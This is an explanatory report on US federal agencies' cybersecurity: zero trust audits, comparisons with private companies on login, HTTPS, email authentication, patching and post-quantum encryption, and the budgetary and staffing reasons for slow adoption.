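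The 2024 figures do have some support. Hartsook said that 99 agencies had a suitable endpoint detection tool and that 78 of them had it on more than 90 percent of their devices. At the end of fiscal 2023, OMB had counted 76 agencies at the easier threshold of 80 percent. She also pointed out that officials had made the test of strong authentication harder by asking whether individual systems and applications were protected, rather than whether employees logged in to the network with a card.

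However, agencies supplied most of the data themselves. CISA's *FY25 FISMA CIO Metrics* (2025) consists of questions that agencies must answer about their own progress. OMB was also still working out how to measure zero trust. Its January 2025 guidance, issued four months after Martorana's speech, listed better zero trust metrics among the tasks for the coming year.

Progress was probably uneven across the five headings. Sean Connelly, who formerly led CISA's zero trust work and now works for Zscaler, which sells zero trust products, told MeriTalk that the September figures showed momentum on identity and networks. Data was further behind, and the central offices bear some of the blame. In 2022 OMB promised a guide to help agencies sort and protect their data. At the end of October 2024, a month after the deadline, officials were only then about to release it.

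### What GAO found in 2026

GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance as They Refine Zero Trust* (2026) compared the plans of 22 of the 23 largest civilian agencies with selected OMB and NIST guidance on zero trust and on planning IT projects in general. By August 2026, five agencies had addressed all of the selected guidance: the Departments of Veterans Affairs (VA), Labor and Transportation, the General Services Administration, and the Social Security Administration.

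Bracken (2026), in *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds*, reported that 20 of the 22 agencies had a complete zero-trust plan and that NASA had partly met the requirements. The Department of Health and Human Services had no central plan. Its officials told GAO that they used CISA's model to track progress across its many component agencies. That approach is reasonable for a department whose components run much of their own IT, but it makes it harder for the department's leaders to decide where to spend money first.

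Agencies did less well at documenting their progress. OMB wants them to record the zero trust maturity of every "high-value asset" and "high-impact system", whose loss or breach would do the most damage. Thirteen agencies had done this for all of them, six for some and three for none. So nine large agencies could not show from their own records how well zero trust protected all of their most important systems. This seems to be the most serious finding in the audit, because spies are most likely to want those systems.

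An agency could fail GAO's test by missing a single requirement. Of the 13 agencies that had documented all of their most important systems, at least eight missed another requirement, such as identifying all the users and devices on their networks. GAO made 40 recommendations to 17 agencies. Thirteen of the 17 agreed with their recommendations, while the Small Business Administration, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the departments of Agriculture and the Interior neither agreed nor disagreed.

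Officials gave GAO numerous reasons for the gaps, including limited staff and funding. Those are plausible reasons for not rebuilding a network, but less convincing ones for not documenting a system's condition. Even so, a department with hundreds of systems would need a fair amount of skilled work to assess them all.

### Why both results can be true

Martorana was describing progress on a list of actions, and GAO was checking plans and records:

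| | September 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Federal chief information officer, citing government metrics | GAO, from agencies' plans and interviews |
| Agencies | The 24 largest, and all agencies together | 22 large civilian agencies |
| What counted | Progress toward zero trust goals | Whether plans and records addressed selected guidance |
| Partial credit | Almost certainly | None in the headline figure |
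| Result | "High 90 percent range" for the largest; 87% for all | 5 of 22 |

An agency could do very well on the first measure by giving all its staff security keys, encrypting its internal traffic and installing endpoint software on 97 percent of its laptops. It would still fail the second, GAO's test, if it had never documented the maturity of two old but important databases. Another agency could pass GAO's test by carefully documenting every system, even if it found that most were in poor shape.

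The requirements had also grown in between. In July 2024 OMB and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, told agencies to update their zero trust plans to cover all their information systems. The new plans, due on November 7, 2024, had to give current and target maturity levels for high-value assets and high-impact systems. Nine agencies had not fully met this requirement in 2026. The documents that GAO later found missing were not yet due when Martorana spoke in September.

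That does not excuse the agencies, which had nearly two more years before GAO finished its review. Plans go out of date, though, and the first ones covered only fiscal years 2022 to 2024. In an earlier audit, GAO had told the Secret Service to update its zero trust plan.

GAO did not test whether the controls worked on agencies' systems, so its audit cannot show that five agencies have zero trust or that 17 do not. The headline that five agencies had "fully adopted" zero trust measures therefore goes further than GAO did. The audit also does not support Bracken's claim that agencies were good at planning and bad at implementation. GAO noted that agencies were continuing to put zero trust in place despite the gaps in their plans.

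Gartner (2024), a consulting firm, had earlier predicted that 75 percent of federal agencies would fail to implement zero trust policies through 2026 because they lacked money and expertise. GAO's 17 out of 22 is a similar share, at 77 percent, but it does not confirm the forecast, because a gap in a plan is much less serious than a failure to implement the policies.

Other audits suggest that agencies with good plans do not always follow good practice. VA and the Transportation Department both passed the planning review. In GAO's cloud audit five months earlier, Transportation had fully monitored both systems GAO examined, but *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices* (Edwards, 2026) reported that VA needed to improve its monitoring and incident response.

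The logging results support the same conclusion. None of the three large civilian agencies that reached the top logging tier on time in 2023 passed GAO's planning review in 2026. But the two audits were three years apart, and the agencies' performance may have changed in between.

### Zero trust against real intruders

These figures count tools, logins and documents, and do not show whether zero trust has stopped or contained an intruder. Hartsook described containment as a goal, saying that agencies should be able to find intruders faster and "keep them from moving around". To show that an agency had done so, investigators would need to publish an account of where an intruder tried to go next and which control blocked the attempt. Most successes would not count as major incidents, so agencies have little reason to publish such accounts, and a lack of public examples would be weak evidence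 against zero trust.

The State Department's discovery of Storm-0558 in 2023 was a partial success for one element of the mandate. The department found the intruders using the kind of log that OMB's data goals require, but only after they had entered its mailboxes, so the case is not an example of zero trust confining an intruder.

A newer case comes from the military, which has its own zero trust program. Bernstein (2026), in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust*, wrote on December 3 about a reported breach of Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform. Experts told her that zero trust keeps changing and is not an end state. The breach would not by itself show that zero trust had failed, because the design assumes that some intruders will get in. The important question is how much of the platform the intruders could reach from where they entered.

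The two main civilian breaches give a rough idea of what the mandate might achieve. Zero trust would probably have helped a great deal at OPM. The intruder who used KeyPoint's credentials would have needed a card to open each application, and isolation would have made it harder to move from OPM's network to the Interior Department's data center. The keystroke recorders on administrators' computers would also have captured fewer useful passwords.

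The benefit in the SolarWinds case is less certain. Agencies had installed the tampered update themselves, on software that needed access to much of their networks in order to manage them. Stronger login would not have kept the update out. Strict isolation could have stopped the attack if an agency had allowed the server to contact only the few outside addresses it needed, because the hidden code had to reach the intruders' server before they could give it instructions. Yet isolation is the part of zero trust that OMB required agencies only to plan and begin by 2024, so an agency with a perfect score could still have been open to the attack that prompted the order.

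## Do agencies lag private companies, and by how much?

In the available comparisons, agencies were years behind Google on zero trust and on requiring secure logins for individual applications, but ahead of most companies at encrypting websites, blocking forged email and fixing flaws that attackers are known to use. A fair comparison needs figures for both sides, which exist for only some practices. Missed federal deadlines don't prove the common claim that government runs years behind the private sector on security, because most companies have no such deadlines and no public auditor to report on them.

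### Measuring the lag

The adoption lag is the date when agencies reached a given level of use minus the date when a comparison group reached it. Suppose the share of agency staff using security keys reached 70 percent in 2024. If a group of banks reached that level in 2020, the lag would be four years. If the banks didn't reach it until 2026, the lag would be minus two years, meaning that agencies led.

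Most studies measure adoption only once, so they give the gap between agencies and companies in percentage points, not in time. Civilian agencies' use of card logins rose about ten percentage points a month around the 2015 cybersecurity sprint but only about four points a year before it, so a ten-point gap could represent a lag of one month or more than two years. If one side hasn't yet reached the adoption level being compared, a study can give only a minimum for the lag.

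The answer also depends heavily on the comparison group. F5, a company that sells equipment for managing web traffic, tested the million most popular websites in about mid-2025. It looked for post-quantum encryption, a newer kind designed to withstand quantum computers:

| Group | Share of sites with post-quantum encryption |
|---|---|
| 100 most popular sites | 43.8% |
| 1,000 most popular | 23.1% |
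| Million most popular | 8.6% |
| Financial companies | 7.7% |
| Governments worldwide | 7.1% |
| Banks | 2.9% (4 of 145) |

In F5's data, governments were almost 37 points behind the 100 most popular sites, 1.5 points behind the top million, and ahead of the banks. Whether governments lag, and by how much, therefore depends on the comparison group. F5 counted governments worldwide, so these figures are weak evidence about US agencies in particular.

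Which private companies to compare agencies with depends on the question. Large banks are a good comparison for judging whether agencies are badly run, because banks are also big and old and have many systems that people are reluctant to change. The leading technology companies are more relevant for judging who could best keep a secret from foreign spies.

### Google's security keys and BeyondCorp

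Google is the usual example of a company far ahead of government. After Chinese intruders broke into its network in 2009, Google began to build BeyondCorp, an early zero trust system that treats a request from a Google office the same as one from a café. Google described the design publicly in December 2014.

OMB ordered agencies to build much the same thing in January 2022, about seven years later. In November 2026 only 5 of 22 large agencies had addressed all the zero trust guidance that GAO checked. GAO examined plans and records, so the exact lag is hard to calculate, but agencies are clearly many years behind Google.

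Krebs on Security reported in 2018 that Google had required employees to use security keys since early 2017, and that nobody had successfully phished the work account of any of its more than 85,000 employees since then. Agencies' use of phishing-resistant login methods had reached only 71 percent by 2024, according to CISA. On those figures, agencies were more than seven years behind Google.

However, the federal smart card also resists phishing. By November 2015, more than a year before Google's requirement, 81 percent of civilian users had to use strong authentication, generally the card, to log in to their networks. Agencies fell behind on individual applications, which the 2024 figure also covers.

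Few companies are like Google. Okta, which sells login services, reported that about two-thirds of its business customers' users signed in with a second factor of any kind in early 2024, while CISA's figure for agencies that year was 80 percent. Companies in general were probably further behind, since Okta's customers had at least bought a modern login system.

Ordinary companies' zero trust projects are also incomplete. In a 2024 Gartner survey, 63 percent of organizations said they had fully or partly implemented a zero trust strategy, but it typically covered half of their systems or less. Agencies might have answered similarly if asked, since 20 of the 22 that GAO reviewed had a complete plan.

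Cloud accounts offer another rough comparison. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that among outside suppliers whose cloud accounts had missing or badly configured multifactor authentication, only 23 percent had completely fixed the problem. In February 2026, 24 of 102 civilian agencies, or about 23.5 percent, had put all of CISA's mandatory cloud settings in place. The similar percentages are a coincidence, because the agencies' test covered many more settings and Verizon's covered only suppliers with a known problem. But they suggest that unfinished cloud security is common in both sectors.

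### Encrypted websites

HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, which keeps anyone in between from reading or changing the page. In June 2015 OMB ordered agencies to use it on all public websites by the end of 2016. In October 2017 DHS issued Directive 18-01, which gave agencies 120 days to make their sites refuse unencrypted connections.

18F, a technology team at the General Services Administration, reported that at OMB's deadline roughly three-quarters of executive-branch domains supported HTTPS and somewhat more than half enforced it. The security researcher Scott Helme, who regularly scanned the million most popular websites, first found more than half of them redirecting visitors to HTTPS in August 2018. By this measure, agencies passed the 50 percent mark at least a year and a half before popular websites did.

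The agencies' lead nearly disappears if the comparison uses page views instead of sites. By Mozilla's count, half of the pages Firefox users loaded were encrypted by January 2017, because the sites people visit most had switched early. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) notes that published HTTPS figures disagree because some count websites, some page loads and some individual requests. Agencies were probably ahead of the typical website and roughly level with the big ones.

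Encryption has since become nearly universal. TechnologyChecker, using data from the network company Cloudflare, put the encrypted share of human web traffic at 98.6 percent in July 2026. The remaining problems are mostly maintenance. TechnologyChecker also found 283,317 domains with a faulty certificate, the digital document that proves a site is genuine. Agencies have them too. Church (2026), in *Public Sector TLS Trends, Issue 0*, found a civilian agency whose certificate for its main web address had expired five days earlier. The "www" version of the address had a valid certificate, but apparently no one was monitoring the main one.

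### Forged email

An email's sender address is easy to fake. DMARC is a standard that lets the owner of a domain, such as irs.gov, limit the damage:

1. The owner publishes a policy for the domain.
2. A mail server that receives a message claiming to come from the domain checks whether it really did.
3. If the message fails, the server follows the policy, which can be to deliver it anyway, send it to the spam folder or reject it.

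Only the "quarantine" and "reject" settings of DMARC, an email authentication standard, protect against spoofed email. Directive 18-01 gave agencies 90 days to publish a DMARC policy and one year to set it to "reject".

Federal agencies adopted the "reject" setting for email earlier than most large companies. Agari, a company that sold email security, found it on roughly three-quarters of executive-branch domains at the October 2018 deadline. In mid-2017, Agari had found it at only about 5 percent of Fortune 500 companies, and the largest American companies needed years to catch up.

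This is the clearest case of agencies outperforming large companies, though the comparison overstates their lead a little. Many government domains send no email, so an administrator can set them to "reject" in minutes without blocking real mail. A large company may have dozens of outside firms sending its invoices and advertisements, and must find them all first or risk losing real mail. Agencies had the same year to do this work for the domains they did use for email, and most of them finished.

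### Fixing known flaws

CISA's KEV catalog makes it easier to compare how quickly agencies and companies patch, because scanners can check from outside whether an organization fixed each flaw by its deadline. The deadlines bind only federal agencies, although CISA recommends that everyone use the catalog.

Ben Edwards (2024), in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, used scans of more than a million organizations worldwide by Bitsight, a company that sells security ratings. In the 2023 data, federal agencies fixed 63 percent more of the flaws by the deadline than everyone else did. The average difference was about 15 percentage points, so the lead is smaller than "63 percent" may suggest. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies met it 53.6 percent of the time and other organizations 34.2 percent. (Help Net Security's *Critical vulnerabilities take 4.5 months on average to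 remediate* gives the overall lead as 56 percent, which appears to be the figure for this one category.)

Agencies therefore missed the deadline for almost half of these urgent flaws. Most deadlines were longer than the directive's normal two weeks, and Edwards found that CISA had switched mainly to three weeks by spring 2022.

Part of the agencies' lead may come from their size. Bitsight found that organizations with more employees fixed these flaws faster, and federal agencies are much larger than the average organization in its sample. Comparing agencies only with large companies would be fairer and might well show a smaller lead.

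However, Bitsight's "government and politics" category, which includes state and local bodies, was among the slowest to fix these flaws and among the most likely to have them. The same scans can therefore support claims that government is slow and that federal agencies are fast. State and local governments have no binding CISA deadlines, which makes it more likely that the deadlines helped federal agencies.

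Technology was the fastest industry, with a median of 93 days, compared with about 175 for all organizations. Bitsight did not give a median for federal agencies, so it is unclear whether they were also faster than technology companies.

Verizon's newer figures show companies falling behind on patching. Organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of the catalog's flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, and the median time to finish rose from 32 days to 43. The typical organization also had 50 percent more of these flaws to fix. The figures cover more than 13,000 organizations, according to CyberScoop. Verizon did not report federal agencies separately, so its data don't show whether the agencies' lead has grown or their patching has worsened too.

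Verizon and Bitsight studied different groups, so their medians of 43 and 175 days are not directly comparable. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, explains that the security company Qualys gave Verizon more than a billion repair records. Qualys's customers pay for a tool that finds flaws inside their networks, while Bitsight assesses organizations from outside, including some that may never have scanned anything. An agency that took 100 days would look slow compared with Qualys's customers but fast compared with Bitsight's sample.

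The public sector does worse at fixing flaws in software that organizations write for themselves. Veracode, which sells software testing, reported in 2025 that public-sector organizations took about 315 days to fix half of the flaws in their applications, compared with about 252 days for all the organizations it studied. The public-sector figure isn't specific to federal agencies.

Agencies probably also run older systems than most companies. In 2019 GAO listed ten critical federal systems, between 8 and 51 years old, that needed to be replaced. But large banks and insurers also depend on very old software, and they don't have to publish a list of it.

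### Post-quantum encryption

When a browser connects to a website, the two agree on a secret key using mathematics that ordinary computers would take too long to reverse, but that a large enough quantum computer could. No such quantum computer exists yet, but GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) reports that some experts expect one within 10 to 20 years. Traffic encrypted today is already at risk, because a spy agency can copy it now and decrypt it once it has such a computer.

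F5 calculates the deadline for switching to quantum-resistant encryption by subtracting the number of years the data must stay secret from the year a quantum computer can break current encryption. If that year is 2035 and a personnel file must stay secret for 20 years, an agency should have switched by 2015, before anyone had settled on a replacement. NIST, a federal agency, led the search for one on behalf of both government and industry. It began a public competition in 2016 and published the resulting standards in August 2024.

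Agencies have been slower to use the new methods. According to CISA's *Strategy for Migrating to Automated PQC Discovery and Inventory Tools* (2024), OMB issued its first memorandum on the change on November 18, 2022. GAO drew three practices from OMB's guidance and checked 24 large agencies, this time including the Defense Department. FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026) lists them:

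- keep a yearly inventory of systems whose encryption a quantum computer could break
- work out what replacing it will cost
- test the new methods

None of the 24 agencies had fully carried out all three, and only one had fully carried out any. Most inventories left out some of the agency's most important systems. GAO blamed a lack of expertise in cryptography, among other things, and officials also lacked automated tools. One department, which GAO did not name, had more than 4 million devices on its unclassified systems and struggled to design an inventory process.

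GAO published these results in October 2026, but it did the work between February 2024 and September 2025 and first issued it as a restricted report with 89 recommendations. GAO did not mention the new orders from that summer in the October version. GovCIO Media's *Executive Order Speeds Up Post-Quantum Cryptography Timelines* (2026) reported that agencies must switch their most important systems to post-quantum cryptography by December 31, 2030. OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) followed two days after the president's order, and agencies had to submit their plans by the end of October.

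Meanwhile, post-quantum encryption has spread quickly on the web. Cloudflare (2025) reported that 52 percent of the human web traffic it handles used this encryption, up from 29 percent at the start of that year (InfoQ, 2025). *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (TechnologyChecker, 2026) reports that, with automated traffic included, the share rose from 32 percent to 57 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

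"None of 24" and "more than half" measure different things, so they don't show that companies are far ahead. A few browser makers and network companies produced most of the change on the web by turning the new encryption on for everyone. The owner of a small online shop that uses Cloudflare has it without having planned, paid for or tested anything. GAO asked whether agencies knew where all their vulnerable encryption was, including in old internal systems, and finding all of it is much harder.

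Surveys of companies' planning are a closer match for GAO's audit. DigiCert, which sells digital certificates, found that 44 percent of organizations had created an inventory of their encryption and 45 percent had a plan for the transition. In a July press release, DigiCert (2026) reported only 2 percent progress in companies' readiness over the past year. These are companies' own answers, and nobody checked whether the inventories were complete. Without that check, many agencies would also count as having an inventory, since GAO mostly criticized what their inventories left out. Both agencies and companies are at an early stage, and nobody knows which are ahead.

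Public websites allow a more direct comparison, and there the military trails its contractors. In May 2026 Church tested 29 military websites and 18 belonging to defense contractors. None of the military sites used post-quantum encryption, while just over half of the contractors' sites that could be reached did. Church attributed the difference to each group's choice of content network, the company that delivers a site's pages to visitors. Many contractors used networks that turn on post-quantum encryption by default. The military sites relied on a contract with Akamai, and nobody had turned the encryption on for them.

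One contract setting might close the whole gap. Church, whose company sells reviews of this kind, warned against concluding that the contractors are more secure. The sample is also small, and the result doesn't cover the military's internal networks.

*Measurement Study of Post-Quantum Readiness of Internet* (Dubey and Varshney, 2026) tested 32,011 domains and found that 49.3 percent supported post-quantum key exchange, which protects traffic recorded now from being decrypted later. None had a post-quantum certificate, so if someone built a large quantum computer tomorrow, they could impersonate any of these sites, whether a government or a company ran it.

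### Disclosure, vendors and different attackers

All these comparisons are biased against agencies. Auditors publish agencies' failures by name, while most private companies choose what to reveal. If a company says in a survey that it has an inventory, the answer counts as a success, but an inspector general would ask an agency to show the inventory.

Breach counts are also hard to compare. Verizon recorded 2,410 confirmed breaches in public administration and 1,300 in finance, but cautions that industries differ in what they must report. Insiders caused 44 percent of the public-sector breaches, often by sending letters or emails to the wrong person, compared with 12 percent in finance. The public administration category also covers governments at every level and in many countries.

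Agencies and banks also face different attackers. Espionage was a motive in 33 percent of the public-sector breaches and only 3 percent of those in finance. Banks face mainly criminals, who usually move on to an easier victim. A spy who wants the State Department's email can't get it anywhere else and can keep trying for years. An agency could have better defenses than a bank and still lose more data.

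Outside scans avoid the problem of unequal disclosure, but they cover only systems connected to the internet. Bitsight could detect about 20 percent of the flaws in CISA's catalog. Neither Bitsight nor Church could examine the kind of old internal database that troubled GAO's auditors. Agencies may do best on the systems that outsiders can check, in which case the scans overstate how well they do overall. The same could be true of companies.

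Security vendors produced most of the private-sector figures. They profit when customers worry, so their surveys probably exaggerate how unprepared both agencies and companies are. They have a less obvious reason to favor one group over the other, so their comparisons are somewhat more trustworthy than their overall figures.

Audits have found that agencies do poorly at two of the main federal practices, keeping event logs and device inventories. There are no good comparable figures for private companies, so the audits don't show that companies do better.

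### The comparisons side by side

In the table, "lag" and "lead" describe agencies relative to private companies. The confidence column refers to whether agencies lagged or led, since few of the lengths are exact.

| Practice | Federal order | Federal level and date | Private comparison | Lag or lead | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login to the network | August 2004 | 81% of civilian users, November 2015 (mostly cards) | Google: required for all staff from early 2017 | About level, perhaps a lead of a year | Low |
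| Phishing-resistant login, including applications | January 2022 | 71%, 2024 | Google: as above | Lag of more than 7 years | Medium; one exceptional company |
| Any second factor | August 2004 | 80%, 2024 | Okta's customers: about two-thirds, early 2024 | Lead, length unknown | Medium |
| Zero trust | May 2021 | 5 of 22 agencies addressed all selected guidance, 2026 | Google: design published December 2014 | Lag of at least 7 years | High against Google; unknown against ordinary companies |
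| HTTPS on public websites | June 2015 | More than half of domains enforced it, end of 2016 | Top million sites: more than half by August 2018 | Lead of about 1.5 years or more | Medium; little or no lead by page views |
| DMARC set to "reject" | October 2017 | About three-quarters of domains, October 2018 | Fortune 500: about 5%, mid-2017 | Lead, probably of several years | High |
| Fixing exploited flaws on time | November 2021 | 53.6% of critical flaws with a one-week deadline, 2023 | Other organizations in Bitsight's scans: 34.2% | Lead of 19 points; about 15 across all deadlines | Medium; internet-facing systems only |
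| Fixing flaws in their own applications | No single order | Half fixed in about 315 days, 2025 (whole public sector) | All organizations Veracode studied: about 252 days | Slower by about 2 months per flaw | Low for federal agencies |
| Post-quantum planning | November 2022 | 0 of 24 agencies fully met three practices, September 2025 | DigiCert's survey: 44% had an inventory | Unknown | Low; audit against self-reports |
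| Post-quantum encryption on public websites | November 2022 (planning) | 0 of 29 military sites, May 2026 | Defense contractors: just over half, May 2026 | Lag, still growing in May 2026 | Medium; small sample, military only |

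## Why agencies are slow and what has made them faster

Most federal agencies blocked forged email within a year of being told to, but they took more than ten years to require smart cards for most network logins. Late budgets, slow purchasing, old systems, divided departments, hiring problems and weak penalties contribute to the delays. Agencies have moved fastest when an order required one action that was easy to count, though such actions are often also easier to carry out.

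### Late money and slow purchases

An agency normally sends OMB its budget request about a year before the fiscal year begins, and Congress then has to approve the money. OMB issued its zero trust memorandum in January 2022 and gave agencies 32 months to meet its goals. The first fiscal year for which they could request new money was 2024, which began in October 2023, so 20 of the 32 months passed before any of that money could arrive.

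Congress often adds to the delay. If it hasn't finished the annual spending bills, it passes a stopgap law called a continuing resolution, which by default keeps most funding at existing levels and excludes new programs, as Rosenberg (2026) explains in *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding*. The current one expires on December 11, 2026, and the administration has reportedly suggested another extension through March 31, according to Trapnell (2026) in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*. An agency that planned to start a new security program in October could then have to wait until April, halfway through the fiscal year. If Congress doesn't agree on funding before the current resolution expires, agencies will face their third funding lapse of 2026.

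Once an agency has money to spend, a 1984 law requires it to let any qualified company compete for most contracts. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) covers 177 contract actions on projects to replace old technology, 87 percent of which agencies awarded through competition. Competition can lower prices and makes favoritism harder, but it takes time because the agency must write requirements, wait for bids and compare them. GAO checked whether agencies held competitions, not how long they took, so the delay is hard to measure. OPM waited thirteen months to use the Cylance tools its security director had recommended, though indecision may explain that as well as procurement.

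New tools also need security approvals, and agencies impose some of the hurdles on themselves. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress in June 2026 that his department writes rules that "sometimes handicap ourselves", MeriTalk reported.

### Old systems and divided departments

Federal agencies spend more than $100 billion a year on IT, and about 80 percent of that goes to running and maintaining existing systems, according to GAO. That leaves roughly $20 billion for anything new, though the 80 percent covers the upkeep of both old and modern systems. Some old systems run software that its maker no longer supports, so newly discovered flaws don't get patched. Others were built to use their own passwords and can't accept smart cards without expensive changes.

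Hundreds of thousands of federal employees depend on the payroll system at the Agriculture Department's National Finance Center, and fewer and fewer programmers know its aging code. In October 2026, *New TMF investments* (Will, 2026) reported a $52.3 million project to replace it. The longer an agency puts off such a project, the more it pays for upkeep and the harder it is to find people who can move the data safely.

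Many departments are also collections of bureaus that run their own networks, so a department's chief information officer may not control the machines that an OMB order covers. The Department of Health and Human Services had no central zero trust plan for this reason. The Agriculture Department had ten separate systems for environmental reviews, each with accounts to protect and software to patch. It is now using $10 million from the fund that is paying for the payroll project to merge them. Its earlier work on merging its security operations centers probably helped it meet the 2021 logging rule on time.

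### Hiring, pay and penalties

The standard federal pay scale stops a little under $200,000 a year, which is less than large technology companies pay many experienced security engineers. Hiring is also slow, partly because recruits may need a background investigation or a security clearance. The government launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to recruit technologists. By early June 2026 it had brought in ten people, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

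An agency that misses a deadline usually loses little. CISA has no power to punish it, and most agencies missed CISA's deadline for cloud settings by at least eight months. OMB did back its 2011 smart card order with a limit on technology spending, but three years after the deadline most civilian users could still log in without a card, so evidently few agencies took the threat seriously.

Officials are more likely to face consequences after a breach than after missing a deadline. OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, resigned in July 2015, a day after the agency announced how many background investigation files the intruders had stolen. Her agency had missed the card deadline by almost four years. Officials have a reason to wait because the cost of acting is certain and falls this year, while a breach may never happen or may happen under a successor.

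Agencies most often blame a lack of money, as 17 of 23 did when GAO asked about logging. This is believable for a rule that would have increased one agency's logs tenfold, but it is also the most convenient answer for an agency to give. Money was probably not the main obstacle to card logins, because agencies made their largest gains in the middle of a fiscal year, before Congress could have approved new funds for them.

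### Fast orders and slow orders

The table compares seven orders. The first three produced quick results and the last four did not.

| Order | What agencies had to do | Time allowed | Scores published for each agency? | Central help? | Recent breach? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber sprint, 2015 | Require strong authentication at network login | 30 days | Yes | Little, but most staff had cards | OPM | Up 30 points in about three months |
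| Forged email, 2017 | Set each domain to "reject" | 1 year | No, but outsiders could check | Little | No obvious one | About three-quarters of domains on time |
| Exploited flaws, 2021 | Fix the flaws on a list | Usually 2 weeks | No | Shared list and CDM tools | SolarWinds | Share of slow repairs down 72% in two years |
| Smart cards, 2011 | Upgrade every existing system | About 8 months | Yearly | Little | No obvious one | 41% of civilian users three years late |
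| Logging, 2021 | Keep dozens of kinds of logs | 2 years | No | Little | SolarWinds | 3 of 23 agencies on time |
| Networked devices, 2023 | List every device in detail | 9 months | No | Little | No obvious one | 7 of 22 agencies two years late |
| Cloud settings, 2024 | Apply all mandatory settings | 6 months | No | CISA wrote the settings | Microsoft's cloud | 24 of 102 agencies eight months late |

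The fast orders differed from the slow ones most clearly in the task they set. Each fast order required one thing that agencies could count, machine by machine or domain by domain, while the slow ones required many things at once or a complete list of something that kept changing. A recent breach isn't enough to make agencies move, since SolarWinds led to both the successful patching directive and the failed logging rule. A short deadline isn't enough either, since agencies were slow to adopt the cloud settings and the 2011 cards despite having only six months for the first and eight for the second.

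Central funding also seems to help. CISA used pandemic relief funds to buy endpoint detection software for agencies, so they didn't have to wait for their own budgets. By the end of fiscal 2023, most agencies had such software on at least 80 percent of their known devices.

The effect of publishing scores is harder to judge. OMB published agencies' card figures every year before the sprint without much effect. The sprint's scores came out within weeks, while Congress and the press were watching, and that speed and attention may have mattered more than publication itself. Representative Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, wants to bring back a modernized scorecard on federal IT when his party takes control of Congress, according to MeriTalk's *Walkinshaw Eyes FITARA Revival, Major Federal IT and Cybersecurity Reforms*.

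Seven orders are far too few to prove which of the five features matters, because the features can combine in 32 ways and the results in the table use different measures. The fast orders may also have worked because their tasks were easier. Changing a domain's email setting is much less work than rebuilding an old database so that it keeps proper logs.

The best evidence on what makes agencies faster comes from comparing the smart card orders of 2011 and 2015. The agencies and the card were the same, but the pace of adoption rose from at most 10 percentage points a year to about 10 a month. The breach, the deadline, the quick publication of scores and the White House's attention coincided in 2015, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The 2015 sprint also required less, because it counted network logins and left out most applications, and it benefited from ten years of issuing cards.

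Bitsight's scans offer some separate evidence that deadlines work. Federal agencies fixed exploited flaws faster than government bodies in general, which include state and local governments that CISA's deadlines don't bind. But federal agencies differ from those governments in many other ways, including their budgets and the tools CISA gives them.

### CISA's cuts and rehiring

CISA supplies much of the central help, including the list of exploited flaws and the CDM tools, and it has lost more than a quarter of its staff. According to MeriTalk, it had about 3,300 employees in January 2025 and 2,389 at the latest count reported by June 2026. Acting director Nick Andersen told Congress in March 2026 that the number fell further during that year's Homeland Security shutdown.

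The administration's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would eliminate nearly 900 more positions. (Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) put the proposed cut at up to 766 full-time employees and $707 million; the two counts probably rest on different definitions.) But the administration has since changed direction, at least in part. In June 2026 Mullin said he wanted to hire about 600 people over roughly a year or longer, once the Senate had confirmed a new director. He did not intend to restore every lost position, and Andersen has argued that filling the most important gaps matters more than reaching a total.

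CISA began a first round of hiring that month. HSToday's *CISA Begins Hiring Push for 329 Employees* reported that Andersen expected about 180 job offers to go out by the end of June. Three months later, about 250 recruits had tentative offers but no start date, according to Cybersecurity Dive. *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that they were still awaiting clearance. The CISA offices that handle security clearances were overworked and on the list for new staff. If all 250 recruits had started at once, CISA would have had about 2,640 employees, or 80 percent of the number it had in January 2025.

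Mullin's larger plan depends on CISA having a director. The agency had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent head when President Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, a security executive at Palantir, in November 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*). Even if he is confirmed quickly, twelve months of hiring would run to about the end of 2027.

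CISA has also lost people whose work matters directly to patching. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped run its tracking of software flaws, was due to start a new job in November, according to *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026). It is too early to tell whether the losses have made agencies slower. CISA still issued a major patching directive in June 2026, but writing a directive takes fewer people than helping a hundred agencies carry it out.

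### The Technology Modernization Fund

Congress created the Technology Modernization Fund in December 2017 so that agencies could replace old systems without waiting for the normal budget. An agency applies to a board, gets the money in stages and pays some or all of it back. GAO found that by June 2025 the fund had put $1.03 billion into 68 unclassified projects at 40 agencies. That is about 0.15 percent of what agencies would spend on IT over seven years at the current rate, so the fund is too small to modernize more than individual systems.

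Eleven projects had saved only $13.5 million between them, though agencies expected to save $1.06 billion eventually, mostly in fiscal 2027 or later. That forecast already looks too high, because the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has cut its estimate for one project from $210 million to $35 million, which lowers the total by about a sixth. The head of the General Services Administration, which runs the fund, replied that GAO had understated the benefits by separating money saved from future costs avoided, according to Nextgov/FCW's *The Technology Modernization Fund has saved little* (2026).

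Savings are a poor test for security projects, because a stronger login may prevent a serious breach without reducing an agency's spending. Of the 68 projects, 37 expected no savings. In May 2025 the General Services Administration began giving priority to projects that would repay the fund in full. Full repayment keeps money available for later projects but discourages agencies from seeking money for security work that saves nothing. The fund may still accept partial repayment for urgent cybersecurity projects.

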